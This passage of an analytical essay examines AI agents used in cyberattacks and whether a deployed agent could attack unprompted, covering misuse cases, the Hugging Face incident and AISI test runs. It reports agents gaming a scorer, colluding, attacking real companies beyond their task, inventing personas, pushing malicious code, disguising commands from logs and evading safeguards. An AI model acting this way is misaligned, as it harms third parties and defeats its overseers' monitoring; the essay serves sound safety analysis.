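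The techniques changed less than the ratings did. The median account used 16 techniques in both halves of the year. Searching for user accounts inside a victim's systems became 8.9 percent more common and automated removal of data 6.2 percent more common, while developing capabilities fell by 12 percent. These changes are consistent with more use of Claude in live intrusions, but they are modest. If many accounts had scored just below the boundary for medium risk, a small rise in scores would have moved many across it.

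Guru and colleagues describe the scores as measures of how concerning a case is, and someone who builds working malware can score highly without attacking anybody. The rise from 33 to 56 percent is therefore weak evidence that agents were succeeding more often.

### What the reporters gain

AI developers get publicity from frightening cases, and they also benefit from showing that they watch for misuse. Anthropic's September report also accuses seven Chinese laboratories, some of them competitors, of copying Claude's abilities without permission. The accusations may well be true, but Anthropic holds most of the evidence. Developers don't always have an incentive to exaggerate, though, since they also have reason to keep quiet about a campaign that they noticed embarrassingly late.

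Security firms sell protection against the attacks they describe, so their statements are more persuasive when they make the threat sound smaller. TrendAI, the business-security division of Trend Micro, concluded from a study of attacks on Japan that attackers' work "still consists of looking for unlocked doors", though AI lets them try many more. Microsoft sells both AI and security products, yet Nicholas Butts, its director of AI and cybersecurity policy, said in NDTV's *Hackers Used 44 AI Agents To Automate Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* that attackers still used easy routes through old vulnerabilities. He thought the state groups experimenting with AI were still far from matching the best human hackers.

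### Cases with outside confirmation

Outsiders may confirm that a break-in happened without confirming that an agent did it. The Artex attacks on Japanese companies are unusually well supported because different parties confirmed different parts of the account.

The security arm of the Japanese internet company GMO examined an attacking server and found that the server had used Artex against about 20 companies. It then found six more servers attacking mainly Japanese targets, but didn't confirm that all of them used Artex. The Straits Times' *Security firm finds China-linked AI agent behind Japan cyberattacks* reports that eight of the targeted companies disclosed leaks in September and October 2026. The Korea Times' *Chinese AI tool behind cyberattacks in Japan* (2026) reports that Artex's developer acknowledged misuse by "bad actors" after South Korea linked the tool to hacks on financial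 institutions.

Mynavi News' *日本企業へのサイバー攻撃に中国発AIツール「ARTEX」悪用、標的は約20社* (2026) reports that the 20 companies were the targets of the first server only and that the eight may include companies attacked from the other servers, so dividing eight by 20 doesn't give a success rate. A company's disclosure also doesn't show that Artex caused its leak.

The evidence about what the agent itself did is strongest for the Mexican breach, because investigators recovered the logs and Anthropic confirmed that the operator had misused Claude. daily.dev summarises research by TrendAI on a campaign, active since late 2025, that also used Claude against Mexican government bodies. The dates, country and model match, but the summary doesn't establish that the same operator was responsible. 佐々木 (2026), in *高度なサイバー攻撃キャンペーンにおけるAI悪用によるスケール化のインパクトと対策*, noted in May that the Mexican government had made no detailed announcement.

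Outside support for the espionage cases is more limited. Microsoft's report on hijacked hotel Wi-Fi supports part of Anthropic's account of GTG-20006, but not its claims about how much the agents did. The evidence for GTG-1002 still comes almost entirely from Anthropic. Trend Micro's *侵害までわずか6分* gives some indirect support for the idea that an operator can leave most of the work to an agent. It analysed 200 recovered sessions in which a Russian-speaking criminal used Google's Gemini command-line agent to run a network of infected computers. The criminal did only 11 percent of the work, which is similar to the human share that Anthropic estimated for GTG-1002. But this work involved moving the criminal's own servers, which is much easier than breaking into someone else's.

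### A breach reported to the Spanish authorities

In September 2026 Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, announced its first notification of a personal data breach carried out with an AI agent. According to Telecinco's *La Agencia Española de Protección de Datos notifica el primer ataque* (2026), the agent used a well-known language model. It looked for vulnerabilities in generic files, logged in successfully and then searched the application for flaws by itself. It found one and was able to open invoices and change personal data. Infobae's *La Agencia Española de Protección de Datos analiza un posible ataque* (2026) adds that a person had chosen the target and started the agent.

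Unlike a company, the AEPD has no product to sell, but its announcement repeated what the affected organisation had told it. The AEPD had not yet investigated, and it said that it would have to analyse the information before drawing conclusions. European law generally gives organisations 72 hours to report a breach after discovering it, so a first notification may be incomplete. The organisation may also have found it less embarrassing to blame an AI agent than an ordinary thief. Neither the organisation nor the model has been publicly named, so outsiders can't check the account.

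The accounts also leave unclear how the agent first got in. Muncaster (2026), in *AI Agent Carries Out Multi-Stage Data Theft Attack*, writes that scanning the files enabled the agent to log in, while Telecinco lists the search and then the login without saying that one led to the other. The agent may have found a password in a file and so gained access on its own. If the operator instead supplied a valid account, the agent only had to find the flaw inside the application, which would still take some skill.

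Simon Phillips of the security firm CybaVerse complained to Muncaster of "too much hype around AI capabilities" and said the case implied that somebody had got past an advanced model's safeguards. That inference goes further than the evidence, because the AEPD called the model well known, not advanced, and didn't say whether it had refused anything.

The AEPD was more careful, saying that one notification doesn't establish a statistical trend but calling the case a significant sign that such attacks were no longer theoretical. For now, the case shows that an organisation believes an agent carried out several stages of an attack on it.

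### Impressive tools with uncertain results

In three other cases, investigators could describe the attackers' tools in detail but had less evidence of what the tools achieved. Symantec captured one set of instructions with a decoy that posed as an unprotected AI service (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). TrendAI found an attack platform built on the open-source tool CyberStrikeAI (The Hacker News, *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets*, 2026). In *BOSSAI*, the security company Acronis reports on its investigation of a system that a lone operator in Taiwan had built.

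| Case | Tools | Results with evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Symantec's decoy capture | About 74 tools; permission for 100,000 steps without human approval | The operators reached the decoy and sent it instructions; no attack ran there |
| CyberStrikeAI | 44 agents, for work from reconnaissance to removing data | Tests for weaknesses at 19 or more organisations; serious compromise at some of them |
| BOSSAI | 12 agents with different roles | Breaches at universities and emergency services; theft of medical and personal data |

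The operators in Symantec's case were looking for other people's AI models to run their attacks. They sent a decoy their full instructions for scanning the internet, stealing credentials and installing cryptocurrency miners, expecting a live model to carry them out. A day later the decoy received a mining script from another address. It ran neither the instructions nor the script, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026).

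The permission for 100,000 steps is therefore evidence of what the operators wanted, not of how long a model could keep working. The captured instructions also can't establish that the agent deployed miners or stole credentials, though TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* states that it did both. The same article notes that Symantec doesn't say how many victims the attackers compromised. Calling the agent "rogue" is also misleading, because people gave it its instructions.

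The CyberStrikeAI platform produced a report in the same format for each of the 19 organisations, which is good evidence that the process was automated. But TrendAI found no evidence of a successful intrusion or theft at many of them, according to Mynavi News' *日本の組織を狙うサイバー攻撃、44のAIエージェントで偵察から情報窃取まで自動化* (2026). TrendAI also doesn't know which models the agents used. Theft is better documented in a separate case that TrendAI investigated, where the use of AI was less elaborate. A human led that attack, used a language model for planning and writing tools, and stole land records, credentials and email from a server that still had its default login.

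BOSSAI has the strongest evidence of harm in the table, though the "hundreds" of organisations in Acronis' report are targets, not victims. Commercial models helped build the system but repeatedly refused to look for vulnerabilities or exploit them, so the operator turned to locally run models altered to stop them refusing. These were less effective and often made mistakes. The operator had told the agents not to ask questions, and they skipped a Honduran military base because they judged it out of scope.

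Acronis thinks the failure rate of AI agents is severely under-reported. That seems likely, because an investigator needs unusually complete records to notice a target that the agents ignored. These failures also came from weaker models, which the operator used only because better ones had refused.

### The lag behind the strongest models

People who misuse AI may often choose models with weaker safeguards, so the known cases may show more about models that are easy to misuse than about the most capable ones. In Anthropic's September report, the only misuse case involving a Fable or Mythos-class model concerned distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The Chinese developer Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cyber abilities this way. It gave up after Fable's safeguards degraded the results, and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because its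 employees thought those models had weaker safeguards. Zhipu was collecting training data, so the case is not direct evidence of what Fable could do inside a victim's network.

Fable and Mythos are absent from the intrusion cases for reasons that do not suggest they lack the ability to carry out intrusions. Safeguards are one reason, and limited access is another, since Anthropic has not made Mythos available to the general public. Fable 5 came out only in 2026, so attackers had less time to use it before the report's cut-off in August. Anthropic can also report only the misuse it finds.

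The study of 832 accounts is even older, ending in March 2026. Guru and colleagues present it as evidence about generally available models, and cite Claude Mythos Preview as a sign of where cyber abilities are heading.

In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview got further than Opus 4.6 on the same undefended network. If an Opus model can break into a poorly maintained server, a Mythos model with the same harness and no effective safeguards very probably can too. But no published criminal case shows how much further it could get against a company whose staff were trying to stop it.

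## What the human supplied, and what an agent acting alone would need

Even in the most autonomous reported attacks, a person had a goal and set an agent to work on it. To judge what the agent could have done alone, we need to know what else that person contributed, and whether the agent could have replaced it or managed without it. The table splits each case into seven inputs. "Both" means the operator and the agent each supplied part of an input. An operator who only downloaded a harness still counts as having supplied it.

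| Case | Aim | Target | First access | Harness and memory | Approvals | Checking of results | Use of the proceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-2002, extortion | Human | Both | Human, at least partly | Human | Human | Unknown | Both |
| GTG-1002, espionage | Human | Human | Agent | Human | Human | Human | Human |
| Mexican agencies | Human | Both | Both | Both | Human | Unknown | Unknown |
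| FortiGate campaign | Human | Human | Human | Both | Human | Human | None reported |
| GTG-50014, data theft | Human | Human | Mostly human | Human | Few reported | Human | Human |
| GTG-20006, espionage | Human | Human | Both | Both | Human, for targets | Both | Both |
| GTG-10007, espionage | Human | Both | Both | Both | Few reported | Both | Human |
| GTG-50020, extortion | Human | Human | Both | Human | Few reported | Agent | Human |
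| GTG-50029, hacktivism | Human | Human | Both | Both | Few reported | Both | Human |
| Online shops, with Cairn | Human | Human | Agent | Human | None reported | Agent | Unknown |
| Dating apps | Human | Human | Does not apply | Both | None reported | Other software | Human |

Some of these entries are based on little evidence. "Few reported" may only mean that the published account omitted the approvals, and GTG-50014 covers several operators who worked in different ways.

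### Essential inputs and shrinking ones

The aim is the only input that a human supplied in every case. A case counts as misuse only if somebody directed the agent, so the column can't show whether an agent would ever form such an aim by itself.

A harness was also essential, but getting one took operators much less work in 2026 than in 2025. Klein had called the harness the hardest part of GTG-1002's system to build. A year later, Anthropic found that GTG-50020 and GTG-50029 had used public frameworks such as PentAGI, which provide much of the same equipment to anyone who downloads them. The hacker who attacked online shops got Cairn the same way.

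People also gave fewer approvals over time, though the decline was not steady. GTG-1002's operators made perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack, while the hacker who used Cairn ran more than 1,100 attack projects in three weeks, too many to supervise closely. The Mexican operator, who came between them, typed far more prompts than either. How often people intervene probably depends on their skill and nerves as well as on the agent.

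The most important change may be in how results are checked. In 2025 GTG-1002's operators had to catch Claude's false successes themselves. By 2026 several groups had automated part of this checking. GTG-20006 used results from security products, GTG-10007 tested exploits on copies of the target, and GTG-50020's workflow tested any access its agents claimed to have. Anthropic adds that GTG-50029 had some agents vet findings from different AI models. Such checks can work without a more truthful model, as long as false claims fail the test.

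Operators kept more control over choosing targets and using the proceeds. Anthropic describes these as among the decisions that matter most to operators, which is probably why they kept them. Agents did parts of this work when operators let them. Claude helped decide where to look for identities in Mexico, and it set ransom demands for GTG-2002.

### From a directed agent to a deployed one

The argument from misuse cases to deployed agents has four steps:

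1. Agents have broken into real organisations under human direction.
2. A company that deploys an agent already gives it much of what the operators supplied, namely access, tools and often memory.
3. The agent could supply the remaining inputs itself or do without them.
4. It could do all this on its owner's computers and under its owner's monitoring.

If all four hold, a deployed agent could carry out a similar attack unprompted, though whether it ever would is a separate question.

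There is little doubt that an agent acting alone could carry out the break-ins. Anthropic found that none of the cyber operations in its 2026 report depended on an entirely new technique. The agents mostly used familiar techniques quickly and in bulk, and a company's own agent could do the same if it ran on a comparable model.

A deployed agent may start with more access than many of the criminals had. GTG-50014's operators needed only one stolen developer token to take over a company's cloud systems, and plenty of coding agents legitimately hold a token like that. Anthropic lists AI agents that victims had deployed among the places where thieves searched for access tokens, which suggests that some of these agents hold credentials worth stealing. But an agent that can only read a calendar starts with almost no access.

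Some harms don't require a break-in. A payroll agent with permission to make payments could change the bank account number on one of them, and its ordinary work already shows that it has the ability to do so. The misuse cases become relevant when an agent would have to exceed the permissions its owner gave it to cause the harm.

An agent acting alone may not have the tools that human attackers supply. According to Anthropic, GTG-1002's developers connected Claude to machines for running commands remotely, to web browsers and to programs for analysing code. A coding agent often has close equivalents, and with internet access it can install more. A payroll agent may have only the payroll program and an email account, in which case it can't run a network scanner even if it knows which one to use.

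A deployed agent could easily do without a human to choose its target, because it is already inside an organisation. It could also skip the approvals, which existed for the operators' benefit. But it would lack a human to question its results, as one did in the GTG-1002 campaign by asking Claude "are you sure?" Without that check, it might spend a week building on a login that never worked. The automated checks of 2026 reduce this problem, but people set them up, and a deployed agent would have to devise its own.

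An extortionist needs a way to receive money and something to spend it on, and an agent has neither by default. This is a serious obstacle only to crimes committed for money. An agent trying to read a secret file or interfere with a test of its own performance could do so once it had access to the relevant system, without needing any money.

The operators supplied the aim, which is a strong objection if we are asking how likely an unprompted attack is, but a much weaker one if we are asking whether we can learn anything from an agent's restraint, because the definition of exploitation ability takes the aim as given. Still, keeping to an aim for weeks also requires some ability, and the espionage groups saved their agents' notes between sessions. A deployed agent would have to keep its plans somewhere its next session could find them, and its owner might find them there too.

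The lack of outside infrastructure is a more serious problem for an agent acting alone. The human operators had servers to receive stolen data, spare accounts and, in several cases, other people's API keys. If a developer banned them, they could come back. A deployed agent runs on its owner's machines with its owner's account, and the owner can switch it off.

The agent's owner can also log every command it runs. In the misuse cases, the people who could see what the agents were doing wanted them to do it, while the victims had to detect the intrusion from the outside. The victims' own controls exposed none of the operations in Check Point's digest, so ordinary defences may not be much of an obstacle. But an owner who reads the agent's logs has better evidence than those victims had, though it is unclear how many owners read them carefully. None of the misuse cases tested an agent under this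 kind of supervision.

### What the agents took to be true

In many of the misuse cases, the operator lied to the model about the purpose of the work. Anthropic reports that GTG-1002's operators told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and that it was helping with defensive testing. Claude's work for GTG-1002 is therefore good evidence that it can exploit systems, but poor evidence that it would knowingly do harm.

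The operators' lie could even make the agent look more useful than it would be to a criminal who told it the truth. If Claude had recognised the theft, it might have refused or repeatedly stopped to object, and the operators would have got less done. But such objections come from the agent's disposition, and they wouldn't hold back an agent that had formed the harmful aim itself.

It isn't always clear what the agent believed. In Mexico, Claude kept asking for evidence of authorisation after it had begun to comply. It had evidently not settled the question, so false belief only partly excuses its actions. In a few dating-app exchanges, Claude recognised the harm and stayed in character, which is some evidence that it is willing to continue with something it knows is harmful, at least when an instruction requires it.

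A deployed agent with no bad disposition or aim of its own could also do harm if a stranger deceived it. GTG-50020 tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into giving up its credentials. A human started that attack, so it wasn't unprompted.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, a large group of agents attacked a real company without anyone asking them to. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent must use one specified flaw to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. The agents were supposed to work in isolation and break into only the test programs. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had discovered a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

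ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the exercises are impossible because the program can't be broken with the specified flaw, and agents given these began looking for ways to cheat. They soon worked out how to generate the right answer to any task. But they thought an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and reject answers obtained by cheating, so they set out to deceive it. Most attacked Hugging Face in the hope of learning how the scorer worked. According to METR, OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have got full marks without attacking anybody.

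Humans supplied much less here than in the misuse cases. OpenAI provided the original task, the harness and the computing power. The agents chose Hugging Face as a target, found working credentials exposed online, gained the ability to run code on the company's servers and reached private records. They used the message board as shared memory, and one agent whose budget was running low left its notes to another with more time. They checked one another's results by repeating them. One agent asked the others for approval to email a dataset's owner, and another vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person.

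The incident weakens the objection that an agent would lack outside infrastructure, since these agents made some of their own. They also took over a cloud machine that belonged to another company's customer and used it as a base. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents at once, some with enough budget to run for days. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that a single long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, so a company running one agent has a much smaller problem.

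The owner's monitoring didn't prevent the attack either, because OpenAI fixed only part of the problem it found. Earlier agents had overloaded a shared software repository on 4 July, and OpenAI began a security investigation the next day. It paused some tests and replaced the repository, which erased the agents' messages. Experiments restarted on 7 July, and by the evening of 8 July new agents were exchanging messages again. The attack on Hugging Face began three days later.

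Agents often recognised in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of bounds, so false belief doesn't explain much of this behaviour. One noted this and continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". Another decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it, but METR found that such objections rarely changed what agents did. METR also searched the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human or reporting the behaviour outside the group, but none of them did.

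Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, thinks the agents could easily have been stealthier if they had been trying to fool people instead of a scorer. In a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), she expects that within about six months, leading agents will probably be able to set up and maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company. One reader replied that "rogue agency" may be the wrong description, because the system was trying very hard to complete its task. Some agents accepted a high risk of failing their own tasks to get information for the others, which doesn't fit that explanation well. But several of them thought their own chances were already gone, so the sacrifice may have been smaller than it looks. The dispute is mainly about the agents' disposition, since the servers they got into were real.

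The test conditions make it hard to apply the result to ordinary deployments. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model running with reduced safeguards. METR thinks the cyber filters on GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part, would probably have blocked many of the actions if OpenAI had left them on. The agents already had a hacking task, so attacking another computer was a smaller step than it would be for an agent that processes payroll. They may also have treated requests from other agents as instructions, since OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in some settings.

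The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts. Those agents made mistakes, some of which went unnoticed for a while. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants such investigations to examine whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, a question outside the scope of this one.

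### AISI's 122 test runs

AISI had a similar incident later the same month. It was running seven models on two simulated networks and had given them open internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* states that in 10 of the 122 runs, an agent went beyond the test and acted against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

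Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs (21 percent) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (3 percent). These rates aren't reliable estimates of how the models differ, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one agent. That agent also left accounts and instructions in public, and later agents found and used them.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people who urged the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to accept the code. AISI found no resulting harm, and the most serious attempts all failed.

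We learn more from the incident about what agents are inclined to do than about how well they can exploit systems. The Hugging Face agents got into a company's systems, while these agents mostly showed what they would try. The incident also shows that agents can choose to deceive without being told to, which a human operator might have had to suggest in an earlier case.

But the agents may not have understood that the people were real. AISI describes the evidence on this as mixed, and an agent that takes a maintainer for a character in an exercise isn't knowingly harming anyone. AISI had also arranged for the developers' cyber filters to be switched off, and errors in some prompts made it look as if the agents could complete the task only by going beyond its intended limits. In other runs, the agents misbehaved even though they had what they needed. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that,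 according to AISI's technical report, nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do on the internet. A company can easily add such instructions, but the Hugging Face agents had clear limits on their task and many ignored them.

AISI isolated the machines within an hour of the security alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. General network monitoring caught it, because AISI had no system for monitoring the agents' actions in real time.

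### How much a clean record proves

A simple calculation shows how much more the payroll agent's clean year proves if the agent is a capable one. Let *n* be the number of chances to steal that the agent has in a year, and *c* the chance that a theft would succeed if it tried. Let *q* be the share of winnable chances that a badly disposed agent takes. On each occasion, the probability of a successful theft is *c* × *q*. If the occasions are independent, the probability that a badly disposed agent finishes the year with a clean record is

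(1 − *cq*)ⁿ

Suppose it has 100 chances and takes a tenth of the winnable ones, so that *n* = 100 and *q* = 0.1.

| Chance of success, *c* | Probability of a theft on each occasion | Probability of a clean record after 100 occasions | Occasions needed to bring that probability below 5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.008 | About 0.45 | 373 |
| 0.8 | 0.08 | About 0.0002 | 36 |

A year without theft is only weak evidence that the weaker agent is well disposed. If the owner initially thought the agent equally likely to be well or badly disposed, and a well-disposed agent never steals, the probability that it is badly disposed falls only from 50 to 31 percent. For the stronger agent, it falls to about 0.02 percent.

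The calculation counts only successful thefts. If the agent can't tell which thefts would succeed and attempts one at a tenth of its opportunities, it will also leave failed attempts behind. The probability that it makes no attempt in 100 opportunities is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, regardless of its ability. An owner who would notice every attempt can therefore learn a lot from a clean record, even if the agent is weak. That depends on logs the agent can't alter, and METR found that about 7 percent of the Hugging Face transcripts contained commands that agents had disguised, apparently in small tests.

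The value of 0.08 is only an illustration, taken from the success rate of the campaign against online shops. Those agents probably used a cheap model, attacked from outside without credentials, and needed only to run code on a website. A payroll agent starts inside, may run on a much stronger model, and would attempt something different. Its chance of success might be close to 1 for changing a bank account number and close to 0 for reaching a system not connected to its own. The match with the 8 percent of AISI's runs that included unsanctioned actions is a coincidence, since that figure measures how often agents misbehaved, not how often they succeeded.

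The assumption of independence is at least as doubtful. A company might have 100 copies of one model, each with one chance to steal. Because the copies share their training, they will tend to make the same choice in the same situation. In the extreme case, where all 100 make the same choice and would succeed or fail together, the company has in effect observed one occasion. Even with *c* = 0.8, the probability of a clean record is then 1 − 0.08, or 0.92, instead of 0.0002. Real copies will fall somewhere between full independence and this extreme, because their tasks and surroundings differ.

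Communication makes the copies even less independent. On 11 July the share of agents on the message board that had joined the attack on Hugging Face rose from about 20 percent to over 90 percent, after one agent confirmed a way in and posted about it. An estimate of *q* based on the agents' behaviour the day before would have been badly wrong.

The formula also assumes that *q* stays the same all year. An agent might take none of its first 100 chances because it is waiting until it has wider permissions or nobody is reading the logs. Its probability of a clean record over those 100 chances is 1, however capable it is. The Hugging Face agents did not wait like this, and Cotra notes that they weren't trying very hard to pursue a long-term strategy. Giving a waiting agent more chances of the same kind would add no evidence. The owner would have to observe it in the situations it was waiting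 for, without the agent being able to tell that it was being tested.
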